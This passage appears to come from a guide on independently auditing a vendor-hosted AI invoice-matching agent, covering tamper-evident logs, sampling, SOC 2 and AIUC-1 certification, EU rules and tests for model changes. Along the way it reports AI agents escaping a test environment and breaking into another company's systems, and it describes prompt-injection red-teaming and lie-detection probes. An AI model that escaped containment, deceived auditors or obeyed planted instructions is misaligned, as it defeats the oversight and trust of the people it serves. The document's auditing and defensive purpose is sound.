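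The gateway is useful because the vendor's servers can reach the manufacturer's systems only through it. If it counted 6,400 requests from the agent in June and the log has 6,000 lookups, 400 requests are missing from the log. A software flaw can cause such a gap without any fraud. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, that left some file accesses out of customers' audit logs in 2025. However, the gateway cannot record what happens entirely on the vendor's servers, such as the instructions the vendor's software gives the model.

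### Sampling and test cases

Reconciliation establishes that events took place, but not that the agent decided correctly. For that, the auditor repeats the matching on a random sample, as an internal auditor would. If a share *p* of the records is wrong and the auditor draws *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this comes to about 95%, as in the internal auditor's sample. Smaller error rates need much larger samples:

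| Share of records that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that there are far more records than the auditor draws. When the month has only 3,000 records and the auditor never draws the same one twice, a smaller sample is enough. If three of the 3,000 are wrong, a sample of 1,895 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That is still nearly two thirds of the month's records, so the auditor's short matching program is a better tool for finding rare errors.

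The auditor must draw the sample from the manufacturer's own list of invoices, because a sample drawn from the log, whatever its size, cannot include invoices that the log omits. If the log omits 30 of the 3,000 invoices, a sample of 300 from the manufacturer's list has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

The last step is to enter cases with a known answer. The auditor might submit 20 invoices from a supplier account that the manufacturer set up, so that any money paid by mistake comes back. Some would be duplicates, some would bill for more than the warehouse received, and some would carry a new bank account. An administrator could also raise the price tolerance from 2% to 3% and lower it again ten minutes later. The auditor then checks whether the agent flagged what it should have and whether the log has an entry for every event. If the log loses one event in ten at random,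 there is about an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 test invoices will be missing from it.

The set should include correct invoices, because an agent that flagged everything would catch every planted fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander want a report to state the false-alarm rate beside the detection rate. They cite a study by Certisyn, the verification company that graded its own records, in which the company's checking tool raised no false alarms on 60 clean cases. That result is encouraging, but a tool with a 5% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of achieving it.

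### How to make a log tamper-evident

The methods described so far can detect a doctored log only where the manufacturer has something to compare it with. Cryptography can make other changes detectable too, if someone set it up before the event.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. For the functions in common use, nobody has a practical way to find two different records with the same hash.

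In a hash chain, the system hashes each record together with the hash of the record before it, so the hash of record 900 depends on all 899 earlier records. Suppose the manufacturer saved that hash on 30 June and an administrator later edits record 412. Recalculating the chain will then give a different hash for record 900, and the manufacturer will notice the change. It would detect deleted or reordered records in the same way.

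If the manufacturer had not saved a hash, the administrator could edit record 412, recalculate every hash after it and hand over a chain that looks intact. The saved hash does not protect record 901, which was added after the manufacturer saved the hash. Checking is also slow, because the auditor needs every record between the one in question and the saved hash.

A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The system hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. In a log of eight records, the proof that record 3 is included consists of three hashes: that of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root.

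An inclusion proof uses a short list of hashes to show that a record is in the vendor's log. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. With hashes of 32 bytes, a common size, the proof takes up 640 bytes. If hundreds of customers share a log, the vendor can prove that it contains one customer's record without showing the others' records.

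A consistency proof shows that records have been added to the log but none have been changed or removed. Suppose the log had four records yesterday, when the manufacturer saved its root hash, and has eight today. The vendor sends the joint hash of records 5 to 8, and the manufacturer combines it with yesterday's root. If the result matches today's root, the first four records are unchanged. If someone altered record 2 overnight, the vendor cannot supply a hash that produces a match.

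Neither proof shows that the manufacturer has received everything. The vendor could supply valid inclusion proofs for 2,994 entries and withhold six others. Numbering each customer's records consecutively would reveal such a gap, but it would not reveal an event that was never given a number.

A vendor could also keep two logs, showing the manufacturer one that includes an embarrassing exception and the manufacturer's insurer one that omits it. Each log would have its own root and pass every test. An outside witness prevents this by receiving the root at fixed times, checking that it is consistent with the last one and signing it. The manufacturer and the insurer can then compare the signed roots. Ghanem and Al-Bander take the idea from certificate transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

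Witnessing a log does not prevent tampering before the vendor publishes the root. If the vendor publishes a root every hour, an administrator has up to an hour to alter records without trace. Witnessing also does not detect a record that was false when the vendor wrote it, and it gives no protection if the witness colludes with the vendor.

**Hardware attestation.** To make invention detectable as well, the agent has to run in a protected area of a processor, where the operator of the machine cannot interfere with it. The processor issues a signed statement that includes a hash of the code and settings it is running. Ghanem and Al-Bander have the auditor proceed as follows:

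1. Compare the hash in the processor's statement with the published hash of the agent's code and settings.
2. Confirm that the key which signs the log belongs to that code, so that no other program could have produced the entries.
3. For every record that the conclusion depends on, check the signature, the inclusion proof and the consistency of the witnessed roots.
4. Repeat the agent's checks with different tools, and report any disagreement as a finding.

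An entry that the vendor typed in by hand would fail at the second or third step, but an entry from badly designed code would pass, because attestation proves only which code ran. Attestation also offers no protection if an attacker compromises the processor or the keys behind it. A correct hash is not enough if a program loads only part of itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of AI safety rules that silently left most of its rules unloaded. Its name and version were correct, so attesting to the package alone would not have revealed the problem. The record has to show which rules were active when the agent ran.

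Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular output could eventually replace trust in the processor. Ghanem and Al-Bander do not consider them ready yet for everyday use with the largest models.

A mid-sized manufacturer is unlikely to persuade its vendor to rebuild the agent around any of this. It can get much of the benefit by having the vendor's system send a copy of each event, as it happens, to storage that the manufacturer controls and that accepts additions but no changes. If someone at the vendor deletes a June exception in July, the manufacturer still has its copy. The copy is less convincing to a customer or insurer who suspects the manufacturer itself, so the manufacturer could also send a daily hash of it to an outside party such as its accountant.

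Making records more durable also keeps more personal data in storage for longer. Ghanem and Al-Bander advise applying these protections only to the records an audit's conclusion depends on, not to everything the agent does.

### A genuine record of half an invoice

All these methods protect the integrity of records, meaning that nobody has changed them. Coverage, or how much of its subject a record describes, is a separate matter. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the difference with measurements that Certisyn reported from its own system, which downloads public web pages and hashes them so that later changes can be detected.

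The system had monitored 3,413 web addresses and made 4,734 observations. Certisyn had to exclude 82 addresses because the system might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, it had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its read limit. For the other eight, it had cut off a compressed file that exceeded the limit once unpacked. The hashes for the excluded addresses were correct and could have been signed, witnessed and attested, but they covered only the beginning of each page.

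Between observations, the hash changed for 298 pages, 294 of which had exactly as many bytes as before. A simpler check that compared only length would have missed those 294 changes. Similarly, an auditor who compares only monthly totals would not notice if someone replaced one €4,000 invoice with another for the same amount.

Suppose the invoice agent receives a 12-page invoice from a supplier, with new bank details on page 11, but the software reads only the first eight pages. The log contains an authentic, sealed record that the agent read the invoice and found a match. Cryptographic checks will not catch the error, because the record is genuine.

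Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt Certisyn's remedy, which is to attach three statements to every important record: whether the observation finished, which population the record came from, and what the system left out and why. In this example, the entry would include "8 of 12 pages". If a record lacks these statements, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that the system observed. The audit report should also give the share of records that have them. This is a good rule and much cheaper than attestation, so a manufacturer that can get only one change to its vendor's log might well ask for this one.

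### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring by the provider after the sale, and monitoring by the deployer (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The Act lists specific contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

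*Article 19* of the EU AI Act, as published by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to keep logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Deployers must also keep them for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* from the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. The IAPP observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

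When the vendor hosts the system, it controls most of the logs, so the deployer's duty may cover few of them. None of the three articles obliges the vendor to give the deployer a copy. The legal minimum of six months is also too short for an annual audit. An auditor who starts work in January could find that the logs from before July have been deleted. A deployer that relies on the legal minimum should therefore export its logs at least every few months.

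Article 12 requires logging but not tamper-evidence, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out. A provider could comply with a file that its administrators can edit at will.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, without changing the text of Articles 12, 19 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For some products in Annex I, the Commission may limit the duties of Articles 12 and 19 where existing product law protects people equally well.

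The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because matching invoices between companies is not among the uses in Annex III. The manufacturer will have only the logging rights it negotiates. It could reasonably copy the Act's duties into its contract, with a longer retention period and a right to regular exports.

### Is checking the log an independent audit?

A vendor that offers detailed logs may suggest that its customers need no other audit. The argument has four premises:

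1. An audit is independent if someone whom the audited party does not control compares evidence with criteria and reaches a conclusion.
2. The person who verifies the log is not under the vendor's control.
3. The log is evidence of what the agent did.
4. A record of what the agent did is enough to judge whether it met the criteria.

If all four are true, verifying the log is an independent audit of the agent. The first is close to the usual definition, while the other three depend on circumstances.

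The second premise is true if the manufacturer's internal auditor exports the log and checks it, but false if the "verification" is a green tick on the vendor's dashboard. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an agent that writes a monthly statement about its own exceptions. They consider this no better than self-review, and think most dashboards offer just that. Whether the premise holds also depends on what is being checked. The accounts staff are independent of the vendor, so they can fairly check whether the agent skipped invoices. But the same log shows how quickly they cleared exceptions themselves, and they should not judge their own work.

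The third premise is the weakest. The vendor's software wrote the log, and the vendor's administrators can usually edit it, so the manufacturer has only the audited party's account of itself. A more independent auditor does not fix this, as the example of the regulator's auditor showed. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, if an audit starts with the lowest passing grade for everything, improving only the auditor or the auditor's tools does not raise the chance of catching the worst kind of fault. Making the log tamper-evident raises that chance by 17.4 percentage points, though the figure depends on values they chose.

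Witnessed logs are much better protected against later changes, but the vendor could still have fabricated entries from the start. How seriously to take that risk depends partly on the vendor's motives. A software company has little to gain by fabricating thousands of routine matches, but more to gain by omitting a few failures shortly before a large customer renews its contract.

The fourth premise, that the log shows whether a decision was right, fails even when the log is accurate. Suppose a supplier bills for 500 valves, the warehouse counted 480, and a faulty connector gives the agent the expected quantity instead of the count. The log will show an order, a receipt and a bill for 500, all correctly matched, even though the payment covers 20 valves that the warehouse didn't receive.

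The vendor's logs also can't show whether the person who approved an action had the authority to do so. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted the authority. Similarly, a log may show that a clerk with a valid password released €80,000. To find out whether the clerk was allowed to release more than €10,000, an auditor has to check the purchasing policy, which the vendor has never seen.

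A defender of log verification can reply that auditors need not trust the log, because they can check it against the bank's statements, the warehouse's counts and the company's sign-in records, which come from systems the vendor does not control. If the log agrees with all of them, item by item and in both directions, the vendor could have invented it only by knowing what those records contained. An auditor can then repeat the match from the original documents to check whether the decisions were right.

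This reply largely works for anything that leaves a trace outside the vendor's servers. It also means that the evidence now comes mainly from the manufacturer's own records, and the log becomes one of the things being examined. Such a check deserves to be called an independent audit if the person doing it has a mandate and written criteria. It covers what the agent did with June's invoices, and a customer who reads the conclusion should not take it as a verdict on the agent in general.

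Outside records cannot verify log entries for events that happened entirely within the vendor's systems. A manufacturer that uses the vendor's agent to check invoices, for example, has no second record of which model version ran on 14 June, which hidden instructions the vendor added that week or who on the vendor's staff opened the supplier file. The manufacturer can recheck an invoice and find that it deserved a flag, but it cannot tell whether the agent missed the problem or the vendor's software dropped the agent's flag, deliberately or not, before sending the invoice on.

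## Limits on auditing a system that another company builds and controls

The vendor holds a good deal of evidence besides its log. The manufacturer can get some of it by contract and infer some from tests, but it cannot get the rest. An auditor should sort the evidence into these three groups before starting work, to see which of the board's four questions the auditor can answer.

### What the manufacturer can see

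| Evidence | Who can see it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, orders, goods receipts and payments | The manufacturer | Whether the agent's decisions were right |
| Price tolerance, user accounts and the way staff clear exceptions | The manufacturer | Whether the company handles the agent properly |
| Audit reports on the vendor, its test results and its history of incidents | The manufacturer, if the vendor agrees, often under a confidentiality agreement | Whether the vendor's controls worked during a stated period |
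| Notice of model changes, names of subcontractors, a test account | The manufacturer, if its contract provides for them | When to repeat tests, and which other companies the agent depends on |
| Hidden instructions and safeguards | The vendor | Why the agent obeys a sentence in an invoice note |
| The model's weights and training data | The model provider | How the model arrives at its answers |
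| Controls at the model provider and the cloud host | Those companies and their own auditors | Whether a failure there could reach the agent |

Weights are the numbers, usually many billions, that a model acquires in training and uses to calculate its answers. Hidden instructions are text that the vendor's software adds to each request, for example to define what counts as a match.

A vendor that rents its model through an account with a model provider does not have the weights, so an inspector could not examine them at the vendor's offices. If the model's developer has published the weights, the manufacturer can download them, but it would still lack the vendor's instructions and the software around the model.

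An auditor who cannot see the model's weights probably loses less than their secrecy suggests, because nobody can read billions of numbers and find out whether the agent catches duplicates. The vendor's instructions to the agent and a dated list of changes could explain a fault in an hour, and the vendor is much more likely to share them.

### Why an outside assessor sees no more

A third-party assessor gets its access from its client, and the client cannot pass on rights it does not have. If the client's contract with the vendor lets it export only 30 days of metadata, the assessor will also get only 30 days, though it may learn more from the data than the client's staff would. A vendor might also show an accountancy firm confidential papers that it would refuse to a customer, but it can decline or change its mind.

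Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found a similar pattern in twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access had partial independence at most. The paper also covers three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In the exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but no document shows that it ran the models. These were evaluations of models rather than audits for a customer, but the manufacturer's assessor would be in much the same position, free to design any test but dependent on the vendor to run some of them.

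Even a well-known evaluator can get very little access. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, which METR published. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved in the break-in. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report. A company that sends its vendor a few thousand invoices a month to process has less bargaining power than METR had after a public break-in.

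Access also shapes the research on auditing. In the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, nearly 75% of the audits were internal, constrained by access to datasets, model parameters or ways to get faults corrected. Only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside vendors, who helped with the evidence but did not lead the audits. Auditors who examined the ethics of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca assessed how its dependence on partners' models and data limited what anyone could audit. Another team audited only one product from the hiring platform Pymetrics because the team could not get access to the other tools.

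These percentages describe publications, not actual audits. About two thirds of the documents only propose an audit method, and the search for documents ended in November 2024. The percentages probably understate how often companies now ask their AI vendors for evidence, but the barriers described in the documents remain.

### A right to audit, alone or with other customers

Financial regulation has the most developed rules on auditing a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, any auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must cooperate, and no other contract term may obstruct these rights. If an inspection would affect other customers'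 rights, the two sides can agree on a different form of assurance.

The firm decides in advance, according to risk, how often to audit and what to audit. It may also use certificates and audit reports from the supplier. For critical functions, however, it must not rely on these alone over time, and it needs a contractual right to ask for a wider scope.

The detailed rules under DORA also allow pooled audits, in which several customers of one supplier appoint a joint team. European banks, insurers and stock exchanges had already audited large cloud providers this way, through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. Pooling makes an inspection affordable. If it costs €200,000 and 40 customers split the bill equally, each pays €5,000. The supplier also has less reason to refuse, because it has to host one visit instead of 40.

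Inspectors at the vendor's premises can check things that customers cannot test from outside. They can ask an administrator to try to delete a log entry, or compare the instructions in use with the version the vendor approved. Their findings apply only to the systems they saw during their visit. A pooled audit for several customers also leaves out each customer's own settings, and the customers have to agree on what to examine. A retailer may care mostly about speed, while a manufacturer worries about altered bank details.

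DORA also lets regulators oversee some vendors directly. In November 2025 the European supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and impose daily penalties on those that do not cooperate.

The manufacturer has no such law to rely on, so any right has to come from its contract. A vendor with 500 customers may well refuse an unrestricted right of inspection, but it could accept narrower terms that cost it little:

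- The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model or the instructions, or immediate notice if the change is an urgent security fix.
- The manufacturer gets a test account and written permission to submit hostile invoices to it.
- After a serious incident, an auditor whom both sides accept may inspect the records and systems involved.
- The vendor obtains similar rights from its own suppliers, or names the ones that refused.

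### SOC 2 reports

Most vendors prefer to give customers a service organisation report, for which an outside auditor examines the vendor's controls once and produces a report for all customers. The usual kind is SOC 2, which follows rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The vendor chooses and pays the accountancy firm, so the audit has the same independence problems as any audit paid for by the company being audited.

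In a SOC 2 audit, the vendor's managers first describe the system and state in writing that its controls meet the criteria. The auditor then tests the controls. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the vendor decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, so it can advertise a SOC 2 report that doesn't cover processing integrity. That category is the closest to what the manufacturer's board wants to know, because it concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised.

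A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year. Suppose the vendor requires a second engineer to approve each software change. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and makes sense. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might also pick 25 changes from the period and find that two had no approval. The report lists these as exceptions, but the auditor can still give a favourable opinion overall, so a buyer who reads only the opinion will miss them.

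Vendors commonly carve suppliers out of the scope of a SOC 2 report. The report then names the supplier's services, but the auditor does not test the supplier's controls. If the invoice agent's vendor carves out both the model provider and the cloud host, the report may cover little more than the software that connects them. The manufacturer then needs the suppliers' own reports, but the suppliers may not give these to a company that is not their customer. In an inclusive report, the auditor also examines the supplier, but the supplier has to agree.

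The other gap is in the controls that the vendor leaves to the customer. The conclusions of a typical report depend on customers removing the accounts of people who leave. If a clerk left the manufacturer in March and still has a working password in June, an outsider could clear exceptions in the clerk's name even though the vendor's access controls pass every test. The report lists these customer controls, and the internal auditor should test each one.

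The report also doesn't cover changes made after its period ends. If that period ended in September and the manufacturer reads the report the following March, the vendor may add its own letter stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has checked the letter.

For a report on processing integrity, the auditor checks that the vendor tests its software before release and corrects the faults it finds. Even a clean report doesn't give an error rate for matching invoices, so the manufacturer can't tell from it how many duplicates get through. The manufacturer's financial auditors may want a SOC 1 report instead, which covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting.

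As of December 2026, the AICPA had proposed AI additions to SOC 2 but not adopted them. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new points on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data and automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The revised criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although vendors could adopt them earlier. A vendor that waits for the deadline and then has its controls tested for a full year might not have a report until early 2029.

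The AI items are also "points of focus". Under the existing criteria, these help the auditor and the vendor judge whether a control is suitable, but the auditor does not have to test each one. Unless that changes, two reports under the new criteria could differ widely in how closely the auditors looked at prompt manipulation. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) covers a separate proposal to update the rules for describing the vendor's system.

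In October 2026 the AICPA announced an assurance certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The combination makes sense because AIUC-1 leaves matters such as physical security to older certificates. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification is still in a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

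AIUC-1 adds repeated attacks on the agent itself. The Cloud Security Alliance, which contributes to the standard, describes a yearly review of controls and quarterly red-teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave.

KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its own agents, which interviews staff by voice to collect their expertise, had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. These included attempts to plant instructions in the agent's input. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the certification was evidence of rigour but "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". Even if an agent passed 900 randomly chosen tests of one kind, its true failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 0.33%, at 95% confidence. Attackers also do not choose their inputs at random, and a supplier who finds one sentence that works can put it in every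 invoice.

AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders argue that the insurance keeps them honest, since AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes damage. The strength of that incentive depends on what the policies cover and how much of AIUC's income comes from certificates.

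### Testing the system on the organisation's own cases

The organisation using a system can also compare the system's output with what actually happened, without examining how it works inside. In the best-known example, a hospital did this with a model sold by Epic, an American maker of medical-records software. The model calculated a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it, although outsiders had published little about its accuracy.

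Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked it at the University of Michigan's hospital. They had the scores the model had produced and the hospital's own patient records, and needed nothing else from Epic. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold they examined, the results were as follows:

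| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. Wong and colleagues at Michigan also calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong's team found 0.63.

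Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning a hospital should do before it uses the model. Different definitions of sepsis may also explain part of the gap, because Epic identified sepsis from billing codes when it developed the model. Still, the news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

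A second Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues (2024), evaluated the original model using only the scores it had produced before doctors began treating the patient. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, they report that its performance fell to about the level of chance. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. This may explain why it performed poorly in the first study.

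The manufacturer has an easier task than the hospital because anyone with the three documents can usually tell whether an invoice matches, while doctors can disagree about whether a patient had sepsis. The test measures how well the agent handled these suppliers' invoices in this period. It cannot be used to determine why the agent failed, and the result does not carry over to another company with different suppliers. The manufacturer should read its licence before testing, because some software licences forbid customers to publish performance results.

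### Has the vendor changed the model?

A test result describes the version the auditor tested. If the vendor gives no notice of changes, the manufacturer can look for them by repeating a fixed set of cases and comparing the answers.

The choice of test cases can distort an auditor's view of how a system has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. But every number in the test was prime, and critics pointed out that the model had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime". On a test of half primes and half composites, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. An auditor who retests an agent only on faulty invoices could make the opposite mistake and conclude that it had improved when it had only started to flag every invoice.

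Newer methods compare the text of the answers instead of their accuracy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the same prompts to two systems several times and calculate

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The function *k* measures how similar two answers are, for instance by counting the positions where they have the same character. Answers *x* and *x*′ come from one system, *y* and *y*′ from the other. If both systems run the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the systems as within them, and the result is close to zero. To decide how far from zero is suspicious, an auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, recalculating each time to see what results chance alone produces.

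The power of a test is its chance of detecting a change that has taken place. With an average of ten answers per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, such as compressing the model to save money. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

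A cheaper test uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, which some services disclose. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues requested only one word fragment at a time and detected changes as small as one step of further training. Their method cost about a thousandth as much as earlier ones.

If the invoice agent returns only "match" or "exception", the manufacturer cannot use either method directly and has to compare decisions, which takes more cases. Suppose the agent used to decide 95% of cases correctly and a model change lowers this to 90%. With 200 fresh cases before the change and 200 after it, a standard test at the 5% significance level has about a 48% chance of detecting the drop. The manufacturer needs about 435 cases each time to raise that chance to 80%.

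Repeating the same cases is more efficient because the comparison no longer depends on how hard each batch is. If the change makes 6% of the decisions wrong and corrects 1%, about 220 repeated cases give an 80% chance of detecting the drop in accuracy. The vendor could come to recognise invoices it sees every month, so the manufacturer should occasionally replace some of them.

A weekly test at the 5% significance level has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter level of 0.1% reduces that chance to about 5% but also lowers the test's power, so a larger test set is needed to compensate.

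A positive result shows that the agent behaves differently, but not whether the vendor changed the model, the instructions, a filter or a connector, or whether the new behaviour is worse. A negative result does not rule out a change that was too small, or too far from the test cases, to detect. The auditor can still use the test for its intended purpose of deciding when to repeat the full test and what to ask the vendor.

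### When more data makes up for less access

Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can make up for poor access with more queries or more computing power. They simulated three audits, using a small neural network called a probe in place of the auditor. In each audit, they trained the probe to give the audit's answer from the information available about the audited model.

The lowest level of access provided only the model's answer. The next level added the scores behind the answer, and further levels added the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations. Data was measured by the number of queries, and computing power by the size of the probe. The researchers ran every combination of access, data and computing power 64 times.

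In the first audit, of 1,650 small models, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. In the second, of 1,500 small models, it had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. In the third, of four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, it had to detect whether a model was lying.

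The table gives the area under the curve for the last two, as in the sepsis study. For the first, it gives the reduction in average error, on the same 0 to 1 scale as the predictions.

| Simulated audit | More access | More queries | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with fairly large probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
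| Substituted responses | Scores add 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first 0.05 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps, except for the smallest probes |
| Lies | The last hidden layer adds 0.13, and each layer behind it 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

In the first audit, data and computing power almost entirely replaced access. The task was to estimate a difference between two averages, which an auditor can do by collecting enough of the model's answers. With 100 queries and a large probe, the answers alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

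In the second audit, neither more queries nor a larger probe made up for the lack of access. A probe that saw only the answers stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance. The developer in the simulation always picked a plausible false response, and a yes or no alone doesn't show which input produced it.

Lie detection fell in between. On average, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. Using 3,000 transcripts with the hidden layer gave 0.98. Mistral was the only one of the four models for which more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

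The probes did much worse on new kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training data to 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes scored close to chance for two of the models. Training on more transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of the lies in those transcripts. An auditor with deep access to a model can therefore still be badly wrong about kinds of behaviour for which the auditor has no examples.

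The first two audits used tiny models with five inputs each, and the third used a benchmark instead of a system in use. The probes were also trained on examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have. The exact numbers will not transfer to an invoice agent, but the reasoning behind the first two results should still apply.

With enough cases, the manufacturer can measure a rate, such as the share of duplicates the agent passes, from the agent's answers alone. A vendor that refuses to show the agent's instructions could therefore offer 5,000 free test runs instead. However, no number of test runs can show whether the vendor's software replaced the agent's real decision with another one, because the manufacturer sees only the final answer and not what happened inside the system.

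### Why vendors refuse access, and possible replies

Vendors cite security as a reason to limit auditors' access, because a thief could use the same access. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with only ordinary query access worked out characteristics of a model, extracted training data, trained a rival model on its answers or got around its safeguards. Security is a good argument against sending weights to customers, but a weaker one against letting an auditor read the system's instructions on a computer in the vendor's office, with no means of copying them.

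Trade secrets are a reasonable concern, since a customer may be a competitor or become one. An outside auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement and reports only conclusions can address most of this concern. Davis and colleagues argue that many other industries have intellectual property and are still audited. Under an international programme for medical devices, for example, participating regulators have full access to the systems they audit. They conclude that "the AI industry must not be an exception".

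That reply is convincing for regulators, who have legal powers and duties of secrecy, but less so for a single customer with a commercial contract. A pooled audit is a better comparison for the manufacturer, because the auditors work for many customers, none of whom sees the secrets.

Protecting other customers' privacy is the vendor's best reason to refuse access to raw logs or an unrestricted search of shared servers. It does not justify withholding the manufacturer's own records, a separate test account or the vendor's instructions, because none of these need contain other customers' data. If many customers share one log, the vendor can use inclusion proofs.

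Vendors can also object to the cost, or say that their contracts with the model provider forbid disclosure. The manufacturer should ask to see the relevant clause. If the restriction is real, the vendor may not know much about the model either, and the board should know that before it renews the vendor's contract.

More access can also make an auditor less independent. Goyal and colleagues contrast embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company and see a lot, with third-party auditors, who are more independent but see less. An auditor who works at the vendor's office under the vendor's rules may come to depend on its goodwill. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by keeping the right to choose the auditor and to receive the findings unedited, apart from redactions for stated reasons.

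### What the audit report must admit

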